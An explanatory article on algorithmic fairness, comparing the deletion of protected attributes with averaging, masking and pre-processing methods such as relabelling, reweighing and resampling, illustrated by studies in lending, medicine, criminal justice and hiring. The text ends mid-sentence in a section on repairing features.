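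Writing for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers attribute the unequal effects mainly to the flexibility of machine learning models. They also found that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups in decisions about whether to grant a mortgage, as opposed to what interest rate to charge. Banning the use of race would do little to change these effects, because race isn't their main source.

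Gillis (2022) simulated a lender that sets prices by predicted risk. *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (Gillis, 2023) describes the set-up, which combined mortgage data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston with simulated default rates. A model learned from 2,000 past customers and made predictions for 2,000 new ones. Gillis argues that excluding race can't guarantee that a model ignores it, and that including race can sometimes reduce disparities. Restricting the model to a short list of approved inputs also has a drawback, because accurate prediction can help creditworthy people whom lenders have historically excluded. Because the defaults were simulated, the exercise tests a legal approach and doesn't measure how much real lenders discriminate.

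### Résumés without names

Employers often hide names to try to achieve unawareness. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), David Rozado gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for the same job, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and gave each label to men and women equally often, the preference for women disappeared, but several models tended to favour Candidate A.

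Removing names worked, but the study's design made that almost certain, because the CVs contained few other signs of gender. Real CVs contain many, such as the hobbies, languages and colleges that swayed models in the experiments described earlier. Hiding names removes only the bias that names cause, so an employer needs a separate test to find out how much bias remains.

Hiding names from human recruiters has backfired. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports on an experiment in which the French public employment service randomly assigned participating firms to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation is that the firms that volunteered were already well disposed towards minorities. Another is that recruiters who could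 see a candidate's background made allowances for things like gaps in employment.

### Race in medical equations

Medicine is a good place to test deletion, because doctors can often check a prediction against a direct measurement. Laboratories use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their result is 20 or lower. A Black patient with a result of 18 before the adjustment would have had 20.9 after it, and would not have qualified.

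*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates from several equations with directly measured kidney function. The median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, were as follows.

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
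| New equation fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term without refitting the equation nearly doubled the error for Black patients. Refitting the equation without race returned that error to about its original size, but in the opposite direction, and made the results worse for everyone else. Equations that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, were more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. Race had partly been a proxy for something that a second blood test could measure better.

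American kidney organisations recommended the new equations in 2021, and the transplant system later told hospitals to correct Black patients' waiting times. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 people had been credited with extra waiting time, two years on average. An equation that underestimates kidney function helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it could lead a doctor to prescribe too little of a drug that the kidneys clear.

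Removing race and ethnicity from a model of colorectal cancer recurrence widened the gap in missed recurrences between Hispanic and white patients. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence When Race and Ethnicity Are Omitted as Predictors* (Khor et al., 2023) reports results for 4,230 patients in southern California. Without race and ethnicity, the model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among white patients. With them, it missed 9.2% and 7.9%, respectively. Including race and ethnicity almost closed the gap, though more by making the model worse for white patients than by making it better for Hispanic patients.

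*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) gives one reason why including race in a model can help. Among 77,836 American adults, a family history of colorectal cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants than for white participants, probably because Black participants' family histories were less complete. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised their share of the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

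In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots and colleagues found that models without race misjudged the risk of diabetes for several groups, but that including race brought patients only small benefits. The benefits were small because including race changes the decision only for people near the screening threshold, for whom the benefits and drawbacks of a test are almost equal.

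### Sex and the risk of reoffending

In criminal justice, leaving sex out of a model can overstate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar ages and criminal records. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5.

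The cause is simple averaging. Suppose that 80% of the defendants with a certain record are men, of whom 60% reoffend, and that 45% of the women do. A model that can't distinguish men from women gives everyone a risk of

$$0.8\times60\%+0.2\times45\%=57\%$$

That is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women. The error is larger for the women, who are the smaller group. Stronger proxies for sex would reduce the harm, as they did in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation.

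A judge who uses a risk score that leaves out gender may detain women who are less risky than men the judge releases. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that using gender in COMPAS could make it more accurate. The main reservation is that these scores are usually checked against new arrests. If police are more lenient with women, part of the difference between men's and women's rearrest rates comes from policing rather than behaviour.

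### The case for leaving the attribute out

*Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) argues against a conclusion these examples may suggest, that a model should have every feature that improves its accuracy. Many models can fit the same data about equally well while making different decisions about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. If one of them has smaller gaps between groups, an organisation can choose it with little loss of accuracy, and leaving out the protected attribute is an easy way to find such a model.

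In the simplest example, a logistic regression on education and sex predicts whether people in New York earn at least \$50,000. With sex included, men needed an associate's degree for a positive prediction and women needed a master's. The model gave a positive prediction to 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Without sex, everyone needed a bachelor's degree, and the rates were 38.9% for men and 44.9% for women. Accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

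Logistic regression is prone to this because of how it uses group membership. It predicts a probability $p$ from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=c_0+c_1x_1+\dots+c_nx_n+c_G\,G$$

where $G$ is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group. The coefficient $c_G$ moves everyone in that group by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, but not in probability. If $c_G$ is $-0.75$, it lowers a 95% chance only to 90%, but it lowers a 68% chance to 50%. A modest average difference between groups can therefore change many decisions around a threshold of 50%.

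Borderline decisions matter least for accuracy. If someone has a 45% chance of a positive outcome, predicting "no" is right 55% of the time and predicting "yes" 45%. Changing the prediction from "no" to "yes" for 7% of the population, all with a chance of about 45%, would lower accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points but could greatly change the gap between groups.

Höltgen and Oliver removed sex, race or citizenship from models trained on two large American census datasets and on Swiss data about 69,372 unemployed people. They used logistic regression and a more flexible method based on decision trees. Accuracy never fell by more than 1%, and the gap in selection rates shrank by 15% to 80%. For race in the American data, it shrank by around 20%.

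Höltgen and Oliver looked at a plan by Austria's employment service to sort job seekers by their chances of finding work. Only the middle group would have received expensive training. The published model took points off for being a woman, and more for care duties, which it counted only for women. It put 5% of women and 3% of men in the lowest group. After political and legal controversy, Austria has not put the system into use. Höltgen and Oliver didn't have the Austrian data, so they built a similar system from Swiss data. When it used gender, their tree-based model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the lowest group. Without gender, it put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men there, and its ability to rank people by risk hardly changed.

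This is good evidence that unawareness can reduce a model's performance very little, but it only covers demographic parity. The four-problem comparison measured recall among a limited number of people selected, which may partly explain its less favourable results. In the New York example, the model without sex selects women more often than men, and slightly overestimates women's chances near the threshold. Höltgen and Oliver recommend fitting models with and without the attribute, and asking for a clear justification before using it. They don't claim that unawareness is enough to make a model fair.

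Their comparison takes the labels as given. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) argue in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that the case for leaving features out can be stronger if the labels are biased. Courts want to predict crime, but their data record arrests. Suppose that people in a heavily policed neighbourhood commit slightly less crime than people elsewhere with similar records, but are arrested more. Adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime. The paper shows that, in general, one should exclude a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

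The same thing can happen with a protected attribute. If the 10-point penalty in the earlier interview-score example was pure prejudice, the model that uses only experience ranks all the applicants in the right order, and the model that also uses group membership does not. The experience-only model is still less accurate at predicting the past scores, because those scores include the penalty.

### What separates the cases

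The effect of removing the attribute depends largely on whether including it raised or lowered a group's scores. Including sex lowered women's scores in the New York income model, so removing it helped them, but in Reid and O'Callaghan's simulation it raised their scores, so removing it hurt them. An organisation that has data on the attribute can check the direction by fitting its model with and without the attribute. If the scores hardly differ, either the attribute added little information or other features contain much the same information.

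A higher score can help or harm the person who gets it. If a model without race underestimates a patient's cancer risk, the patient may be denied screening, and if a model without sex overestimates a woman's risk of reoffending, she may be kept in jail. The kidney equation harmed Black patients by making them look healthier than they were.

Whether the attribute's effect on predictions was justified depends on the label. If the label is close to the truth, as with measured kidney function, the attribute may carry real information, and deleting it then reduces accuracy unless something better replaces it. If the label is unfairly biased against a group, deletion can improve decisions even as measured accuracy falls, provided that proxies don't reproduce the bias. If the label measures the wrong thing, as medical costs did, it may matter little whether the attribute is in the model.

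An organisation can't tell which of these situations it is in by fitting the model with and without the attribute. Obermeyer and colleagues could tell because they had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the costs. An employer usually has nothing comparable for the applicants it rejected, because it never saw them do the job.

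## Can a model use the attribute in training and ignore it in decisions?

An organisation can train a model with the protected attribute included, so that other features don't absorb the attribute's effect, and then neutralise the attribute when scoring people. Applicants who differ only in race or sex then receive the same score, as they would from a model trained without the attribute (unawareness), but the two models give the other features different weights.

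### Averaging over the groups

The usual way to neutralise the attribute is to score every person as if they belonged to each group in turn, and then average the scores. Let $m(x,a)$ be the fitted model's prediction for someone with features $x$ in group $a$. The new score is

$$f(x)=\sum_a P(A=a)\,m(x,a)$$

where $P(A=a)$ is the group's share of the population.

In the interview example, a regression that includes group membership recovers the rule behind past scores, $50+5x-10s$, with its 10-point penalty for group B. The groups are the same size, so each gets a weight of one half:

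$$f(x)=\tfrac12(50+5x)+\tfrac12(40+5x)=45+5x$$

| Model | Score | Group A average | Group B average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group included | $50+5x-10s$ | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Group deleted | $40+6x$ | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Group included, then averaged | $45+5x$ | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The last gap is exactly what the difference in experience explains.

Deleting the attribute also averages over the groups, but with weights that depend on the person's features:

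$$E[Y\mid X=x]=\sum_a P(A=a\mid X=x)\,m(x,a)$$

In the example, the model treats someone with 8 years of experience as 20% likely to be in group B and deducts 2 points. It treats someone with 2 years as 80% likely and deducts 8. Averaging with fixed weights deducts 5 points from everyone, so only experience affects the ranking. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the result of the first formula an "unawareness price" and the result of the second a "discrimination-free" price.

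Before the method was used in insurance, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for decisions where the law bans the use of traits such as race and people disagree about using correlated features such as postcodes and credit scores. They wanted to remove the proxy effects while losing less accuracy than they would by dropping the contested features. They illustrated the method with data from an American programme that profiles unemployed workers.

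Ghili and colleagues built on later work by Žliobaitė and Custers (2016) to develop a version for classifiers, called train-then-mask. They fit the best model they can on all the features, then give everyone the same value for the trait, such as treating everyone as a woman. They then add the same constant to every score, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible. In a linear model, this ranks people in the same order as averaging does.

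### Results on real data

Ghili and colleagues tested their method with a linear classifier on three public datasets. Each cell below gives the gap in selection rates between the groups, followed by the model's accuracy.

| Prediction and trait | Trait included | Trait deleted | Trained, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 17 points, 82.5% | 16 points, 82.4% | 9 points, 82.3% |
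| Good credit, by age | 26 points, 75% | 23 points, 73% | 19 points, 74% |
| Reoffending, by race | 35 points, 76.8% | 22 points, 76.5% | 20 points, 76.6% |

Masking left the smallest gap each time, with little loss of accuracy. The improvement over deletion was large only for income, and most of it came from selecting fewer men (18.8% instead of 24.3%) rather than more women (9.6% instead of 8.0%).

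These tests treat the labels as correct, so they can't show whether the method undoes biased decisions. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested this by adding artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to about 2 million real American mortgage decisions. He knew the original decisions, so he could check how many a corrected model recovered. A model that didn't use ethnicity reproduced the bias. Averaging and the other corrections he tried could recover some of the original decisions, but the results depended on whether the bias acted through a proxy.

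If loan officers refuse everyone from a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood, they treat its Hispanic and other residents alike. Ethnicity then adds nothing to a prediction that already uses neighbourhood, so averaging over ethnicity doesn't change the prediction. Averaging over sex would likewise leave the unfair weight on career breaks in place, because interviewers applied it equally to men and women.

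Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, separate "legitimate" features, such as education and credit history, from "suspect" ones, such as an address. If there are no suspect features, they fit a regression on the legitimate features and the protected attribute, then predict from the legitimate features alone, which in a linear model amounts to averaging over the protected attribute. If there are suspect features, the part of the score that the legitimate features don't explain must be uncorrelated with the protected attribute. An address can then help to distinguish good borrowers from bad ones, but not through its correlation with race. Johnson and colleagues leave people outside the model to decide which features are suspect.

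Averaging also causes difficulty when a group is small. Hispanic and Latino applicants made up 7.2% of Tenev's sample, so an averaged score is almost entirely the prediction for everyone else. Lenders refused Hispanic and Latino applicants more often overall, but among people whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, lenders refused 75% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 80% of others. Averaging those two rates by population share gives 79.6%, which hides that heavy debt was a slightly weaker sign of refusal in the smaller group. Tenev instead proposes approving anyone whom the model would approve as a member of either group.

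*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) proposes a version of averaging for criminal justice, as well as a model that learns its weights from white defendants only and applies them to everyone. The second model makes sense if policing has distorted Black defendants' records more than white defendants'. Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* reports that these approaches could reduce the number of Black defendants wrongfully detained before trial.

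### When the attribute's effect is real

Averaging removes the whole measured effect of the trait, whatever caused it. That is correct if prejudice caused the 10-point penalty in the interview example. But suppose group B's experience came from less relevant jobs, the records don't show this, and its members performed 10 points worse than group A members with the same years of experience. The averaged scores would then be 5 points too high for group B and 5 points too low for group A. The revised version of Johnson's paper, *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables*, therefore argues that one can define fairness precisely only when the data include all the relevant features.

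Averaging can do more harm than deletion. In the version of the example where group B's 10-point bonus was deserved, deleting the trait puts group B 8 points behind, because the lower weight on experience preserves a little of the bonus. Averaging keeps the full weight of 5 points per year and puts group B 10 points behind.

When a trait affects the outcome, averaging over it also makes scores poorly calibrated. Suppose half of all defendants have long criminal records and half have short ones, and men reoffend more often than women with similar records.

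| Record | Share who are men | Men who reoffend | Women who reoffend | All who reoffend | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 60% | 45% | 57% | 52.5% |
| Short | 20% | 30% | 15% | 18% | 22.5% |

Men are half of all defendants, so each averaged score is midway between the men's rate and the women's. But 57% of people who score 52.5% reoffend, and 18% of those who score 22.5% do, so the first score is too low and the second is too high. Deleting sex would give scores of 57% and 18%, which are wrong for each sex but correct for each type of record as a whole. Ghili and colleagues accept that methods for removing proxy effects, including their own, don't satisfy calibration.

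In this example the scores have the right average, 37.5%, but they wouldn't if sex mattered more for some records than for others. If 25% of women with short records reoffended, the scores would average 40%, although 41.5% of defendants reoffended. An insurer with the same problem would collect too little in premiums to cover its expected claims. Tenev suggests rescaling the predictions. Lindholm and colleagues allow weights other than the population shares, and here weighting men at 65% instead of 50% would raise the average to 41.5%.

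### Telling the trait apart from its proxies

The method also depends on the model attributing the trait's effect to the trait itself. Suppose everyone in group B lives in one postcode and nobody else does. It is then impossible to tell from the data whether the 10-point penalty comes from the group or the postcode. Ridge regression would put about 5 points on each, so averaging over the groups would leave a gap of about 15 points. Lasso, which tends to drop redundant features, might put nearly all of the penalty on either one. Depending on the split, the remaining gap could be anywhere from 10 to 20 points, although every split fits the past scores equally well.

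Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, found that the weights lasso gave to protected attributes in American mortgage data and German credit data were inconsistent from one model to another. When Gillis assigned everyone the same race or sex, the models produced meaningfully different outcomes and disparities. An organisation could therefore follow the procedure correctly and still not know how much of the attribute's effect it had removed. Refitting the model on different samples of the data would at least show whether the weight on the attribute is stable.

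Averaging also requires predictions about kinds of people who may be very rare. If almost nobody in group B had more than 8 years of experience, the score of an applicant with 12 years would depend partly on how the model extrapolates to members of group B with 12. Altenburger and Ho studied this problem in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, where targeting food-safety inspections with consumer data can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. They found that Pope and Sydnor's method may be of limited help when the groups' features differ a lot, and that common machine-learning techniques make the extrapolation problem worse.

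### Irrelevant proxies and open thresholds

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley's *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) objects to methods that use the protected attribute in training but withhold it from the finished model, mainly those meant to make selection rates more equal. A model that doesn't receive people's sex as an input can raise women's selection rate only by favouring people who resemble women in other ways.

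In one simulation, an employer had hired purely on experience, of which men had more, and the model could use both experience and hair length. A constraint that pushed the model towards equal hiring rates for men and women made it favour long hair. This nearly equalised the rates, but the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and helped some long-haired men who had much less.

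The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to "rejected", to imitate past discrimination, and trained models on the result. The other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). Adding the constraint changed 43 test applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose other features resembled those of men. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, a 2020 paper that develops this criticism, points out that such a model favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones such as machine learning. The constraint is meant to help women, but it would therefore put a woman who chose machine learning at a disadvantage.

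Lipton and colleagues recommend using the trait openly, with a separate threshold for each group. They prove that no model with the same selection rates, blind or not, can be more accurate, because separate thresholds select the most promising people from each group. In the admissions data, the unconstrained model admitted women at 71% of the men's rate, and the constraint could raise this only to 78%. Separate thresholds made the two rates almost equal and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with the constrained model.

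This objection is much weaker against averaging, which Lipton and colleagues didn't test. In their hiring example, hair length doesn't help predict past decisions once the model includes work experience, so an ordinary model gives it no weight and averaging doesn't add any. Ghili and colleagues prove that masking preserves the ranking within each group if the model is "separable", meaning that how it ranks two members of the same group doesn't depend on which group they belong to. Linear and logistic models without interactions between the trait and other features meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. In a neural network they trained on the credit data, masking age still reversed the order of 26% of same-group pairs, compared with 33% when they deleted age.

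Averaging is also meant only to stop sex from affecting the scores, not to equalize selection rates. It would leave most of the gap in the hiring example, because men's longer experience explains that part. An employer that wants equal selection rates would do better with separate thresholds, if the law allows them.

Equalising selection rates can even be the wrong correction. Ghili and colleagues invented an example in which a college admits three of four applicants from a protected group and two of four from outside it. The college rejects the fourth applicant from the protected group but admits someone from outside it with the same test score and activities. Equalising the rates would mean admitting one fewer applicant from the protected group or one more from outside it, whereas removing the penalty against the protected group would widen the gap in its favour.

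Lipton and colleagues also criticize changing the training data until the groups have equal positive rates, and their objection applies more directly to this method. On the income data, Ghili and colleagues found that relabelling reduced the gap in selection rates to 5 points, compared with 9 for masking. But relabelling reversed the order of 11% of same-group pairs, while masking the linear model reversed none.

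## How do relabelling, reweighing and resampling change the training data?

Pre-processing changes the past records, while averaging and masking leave them alone and change how the model uses the protected attribute. The pre-processing methods of Kamiran and Calders give both groups the same acceptance rate.

The methods also keep the total number of acceptances the same, because each acceptance often uses up something limited, such as a bank's loans or a university's places. The employer in the table of ten applicants accepted six people, so a corrected table should still have six acceptances, three for the five men and three for the five women.

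### Relabelling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes some rejected women to "accepted" and the same number of accepted men to "rejected". Let $g$ be the gap in acceptance rates, $n_w$ and $n_m$ the numbers of women and men, and $n$ the total. Each pair of changes raises the women's rate by $1/n_w$ and lowers the men's by $1/n_m$, so after $M$ pairs the gap is

$$g-M\left(\frac{1}{n_w}+\frac{1}{n_m}\right)=g-M\,\frac{n}{n_w n_m}$$

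Setting this to zero gives the number of pairs to change:

$$M=\frac{g\,n_w n_m}{n}=\frac{0.4\times5\times5}{10}=1$$

When $M$ isn't a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slight gap in the women's favour.

To decide whose labels to change, they fit a ranker, which is any model that scores people by how likely they are to have a positive label. Here the ranker is the naive Bayes model whose scores appear in the table of applicants. They then make two lists:

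- The promotion list contains the rejected women, highest score first: applicant 7 (40%), then applicants 6 and 9 (2% each).
- The demotion list contains the accepted men, lowest score first: applicant 4 (69%), applicant 2 (89%), then applicants 1 and 3 (98% each).

One pair has to change, so the person at the top of each list gets a new label. Applicant 7 changes from rejected to accepted, and applicant 4 changes from accepted to rejected. Three of the five men and three of the five women now have a positive label.

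Kamiran and Calders choose people near the borderline because changing their labels should affect the accuracy of the final model least. Another reason is that prejudice is most likely to change the decisions about these people. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, imagine a recruiter who scores each applicant honestly as $r$, adds a bonus $b$ for men, subtracts $b$ for women, and accepts anyone whose total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The prejudice changes the decision only for men with $r$ between $\theta-b$ and $\theta$, and for women with $r$ between $\theta$ and $\theta+b$. Relabelling tries to find these people and reverse the decisions about them.

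The ranker learns from the same records that may be biased, and in this example it also uses sex. Using sex doesn't change the order within each list, because each list contains only one sex and a naive Bayes model multiplies every woman's odds by the same factor for being a woman. But bias that works through other features can distort the order. If the employer looked down on education jobs because women applied for them, applicants 6 and 9 may have scored 2% partly for that reason, and relabelling would pass over them.

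### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label alone and makes some examples count more than others. The weight for a group $a$ and label $y$ is the share of people one would expect to find with that combination if group and label were independent, divided by the share one actually finds:

$$W(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were independent, accepted women would make up 30% of all applicants. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

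| Group and label | Expected share | Observed share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Rejected women | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 3 × 0.67 = 2 |
| Accepted men | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 |
| Rejected men | 20% | 10% | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

Each sex now has a weighted acceptance rate of $3/(3+2)=60\%$, and the weights still add up to ten people.

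A learning algorithm that works by counting, such as naive Bayes, counts applicant 5 as two rejected men. One that works by minimising errors multiplies each person's error by their weight:

$$\text{minimise}\quad\sum_i W(a_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x_i)$ is when the label is $y_i$. A mistake about applicant 5 counts three times as much as a mistake about applicant 7. Since applicant 5 is the only rejected man, he carries a fifth of the total weight, and whatever he put on his form will influence the model a great deal. The same can happen in a large dataset if one combination of group and label is rare.

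Reweighing needs no ranker, but it gives the same weight to a rejected woman who narrowly missed acceptance and one who was nowhere near it. It also makes the label independent of sex only in the training data as a whole. All three people who applied for education jobs are still labelled as rejected, whatever their weight, so a model that uses job type will probably keep rejecting such applicants.

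The reweighing formula pushes both groups towards the same positive rate whether or not the original labels were right. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this implicitly enforces demographic parity, so it can reduce positive predictions for the group with the higher base rate.

### Resampling

Some learning algorithms can't use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders build a new training set by dropping some people and duplicating others until each combination of group and label has its expected size. With ten applicants, the new set has three accepted women instead of two, two rejected women instead of three, three accepted men instead of four, and two rejected men instead of one.

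Uniform sampling draws people at random from each combination, and can draw the same person more than once. Averaged over many samples, it has the same effect as reweighing, but a single sample can lose information. When it draws three times from applicants 8 and 10, the accepted women, there is a one in four chance that it picks the same woman every time, leaving the other out of the data.

Preferential sampling, like relabelling, uses a ranker to find the people closest to the borderline, and it removes or duplicates them. From the groups that are too large, it removes the highest-scoring rejected woman (applicant 7) and the lowest-scoring accepted man (applicant 4). In the groups that are too small, it duplicates the lowest-scoring accepted woman (applicant 8) and the highest-scoring rejected man (applicant 5). If it needs several duplicates, it moves each person it has copied to the end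 of the list, so that the next copy is of somebody else.

The full results for the ten applicants are as follows.

| No. | Sex | Score | Original label | Label after relabelling | Weight after reweighing | Copies after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 98% | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | M | 89% | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | M | 98% | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | M | 69% | Yes | **No** | 0.75 | 0 |
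| 5 | M | 30% | No | No | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | F | 2% | No | No | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | F | 40% | No | **Yes** | 0.67 | 0 |
| 8 | F | 76% | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | F | 2% | No | No | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | F | 93% | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 1 |

Preferential sampling drops the two people whose labels relabelling changes. If the employer treated applicant 7 unfairly, relabelling gives the model a corrected example to learn from, whereas preferential sampling only removes the misleading one.

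### When part of the gap has an accepted explanation

Relabelling, reweighing and resampling all remove the entire gap between the groups. Žliobaitė and colleagues argue that this goes too far when something other than prejudice accounts for part of the gap. They illustrate this with a fictitious university that receives applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men for two programmes. One of them, medicine, is harder to get into, and most of the women apply for it.

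| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 120 of 800 accepted (15%) | 50 of 200 accepted (25%) |
| Computer science | 70 of 200 accepted (35%) | 360 of 800 accepted (45%) |
| Overall | 190 of 1,000 accepted (19%) | 410 of 1,000 accepted (41%) |

The overall gap is 22 points, but within each programme it is only 10. To separate the explained part, Žliobaitė and colleagues first estimate the acceptance rate each programme $e$ would have had without prejudice. They take the simple average of the men's rate and the women's rate:

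$$P^*(+\mid e)=\frac{P(+\mid e,\text{men})+P(+\mid e,\text{women})}{2}$$

This gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. The explained part of the gap is the gap that would remain if everyone faced these rates and only the choice of programme differed:

$$D_{\text{expl}}=\sum_e\big[P(e\mid\text{men})-P(e\mid\text{women})\big]\,P^*(+\mid e)$$

$$D_{\text{expl}}=(0.2-0.8)\times20\%+(0.8-0.2)\times40\%=12\text{ points}$$

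The unexplained part is whatever is left, $22-12=10$ points.

To remove only those 10 points, the university would give men and women the same rate within each programme. Women's overall rate would rise to 24% and men's would fall to 36%. Full correction would instead bring both overall rates to 30%. If the university spread those changes evenly over the two programmes, women's rate would be 12 points higher than men's in each.

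| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | Women overall | Men overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Unexplained gap removed | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| Whole gap removed | 26% | 14% | 46% | 34% | 30% | 30% |

If the university had been fair from the start, with rates of 20% and 40% for everyone, the overall gap would still have been 12 points, and full correction would have created the same 12-point advantage for women.

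Ignoring the choice of programme can also hide prejudice. Suppose the acceptance rates for women and men in each programme stay as they were in the original records, but 80% of the women apply for computer science and 80% of the men for medicine. Women's overall acceptance rate is then 31% and men's is 29%. A correction based only on these overall rates would take acceptances away from women, even though their acceptance rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's in both programmes.

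Žliobaitė and colleagues remove the unexplained part by applying the earlier methods separately within each programme. They call these versions local massaging and local preferential sampling. For local massaging, they fit a ranker to the medicine applicants alone, then change the labels of 40 borderline women to "accepted" and 10 borderline men to "rejected". In computer science, they change 10 women to "accepted" and 40 men to "rejected". This changes 100 labels in total, compared with 220 for full relabelling.

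The number of promotions in a programme needn't match the number of demotions. Medicine now accepts 200 people instead of 170, and computer science accepts 400 instead of 430, because the method averages the men's and women's acceptance rates without regard to how many of each applied. Keeping the actual overall rates, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would attribute some of the prejudice to the programme and raise the "explained" part of the gap from 12 percentage points to 15.6. Medicine's rate, for example, is low partly because most of its applicants were women and the university marked women down.

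The simple average is the right target only if prejudice helped men about as much as it hurt women. If it only hurt women, the right targets would be the men's rates of 25% and 45%, and no one would need to be demoted. We can't tell from the records which is true. Žliobaitė and colleagues say that keeping the number of acceptances fixed may suit scholarships and university places better than loans, because a lender can accept everyone who qualifies.

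For the ten job applicants, the type of job is the obvious choice of accepted factor. No man applied for an education job, so there is no men's rate to average there, but one can use the women's rate of zero. The explained gap is then 55 points, which is 15 more than the actual gap between men and women. Those 15 points are an advantage for women, and they come entirely from the rejection of applicant 5 in healthcare. On this view, the employer had no prejudice against women to correct, and relabelling applicants 4 and 7 would add to women's existing advantage. However, one rejection is very weak evidence of an advantage.

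How much of a gap counts as discrimination depends on which factors one accepts as explaining it. In a widely used dataset on American incomes, whether someone is recorded as a husband or a wife "explains" much of the gap between men and women, but only because it reveals their sex. Weekly working hours are a more plausible explanation. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave this choice to the law or to experts in the field. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker could exploit this choice, since the right factor can excuse almost any gap.

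If a university sorts applicants by programme, grades, school and experience all at once, each combination may contain only one person, leaving nobody to compare them with. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead use a clustering algorithm to sort similar people into 5 to 16 groups. They leave out features that are very closely tied to sex, so that the groups don't simply separate men from women.

Correcting for one factor at a time isn't enough either, because a change that equalises one set of groups can make another set less equal. After *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) applied local massaging to the income data, 97 of 376 subgroups still showed discrimination.

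### Repairing the features

The methods so far change an example's label or how much it counts, and leave its features as they were. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) instead keep the labels and change the features until they can no longer be used to tell which group someone belongs to.

Their example uses invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repair finds each person's rank within their own group, then replaces their score with the score at that rank in a shared distribution that lies between the two. Let $F_a(x)$ be the share of group $a$ that scores $x$ or less, and $F_{\text{mid}}$ the same function for the shared distribution. The repaired score is

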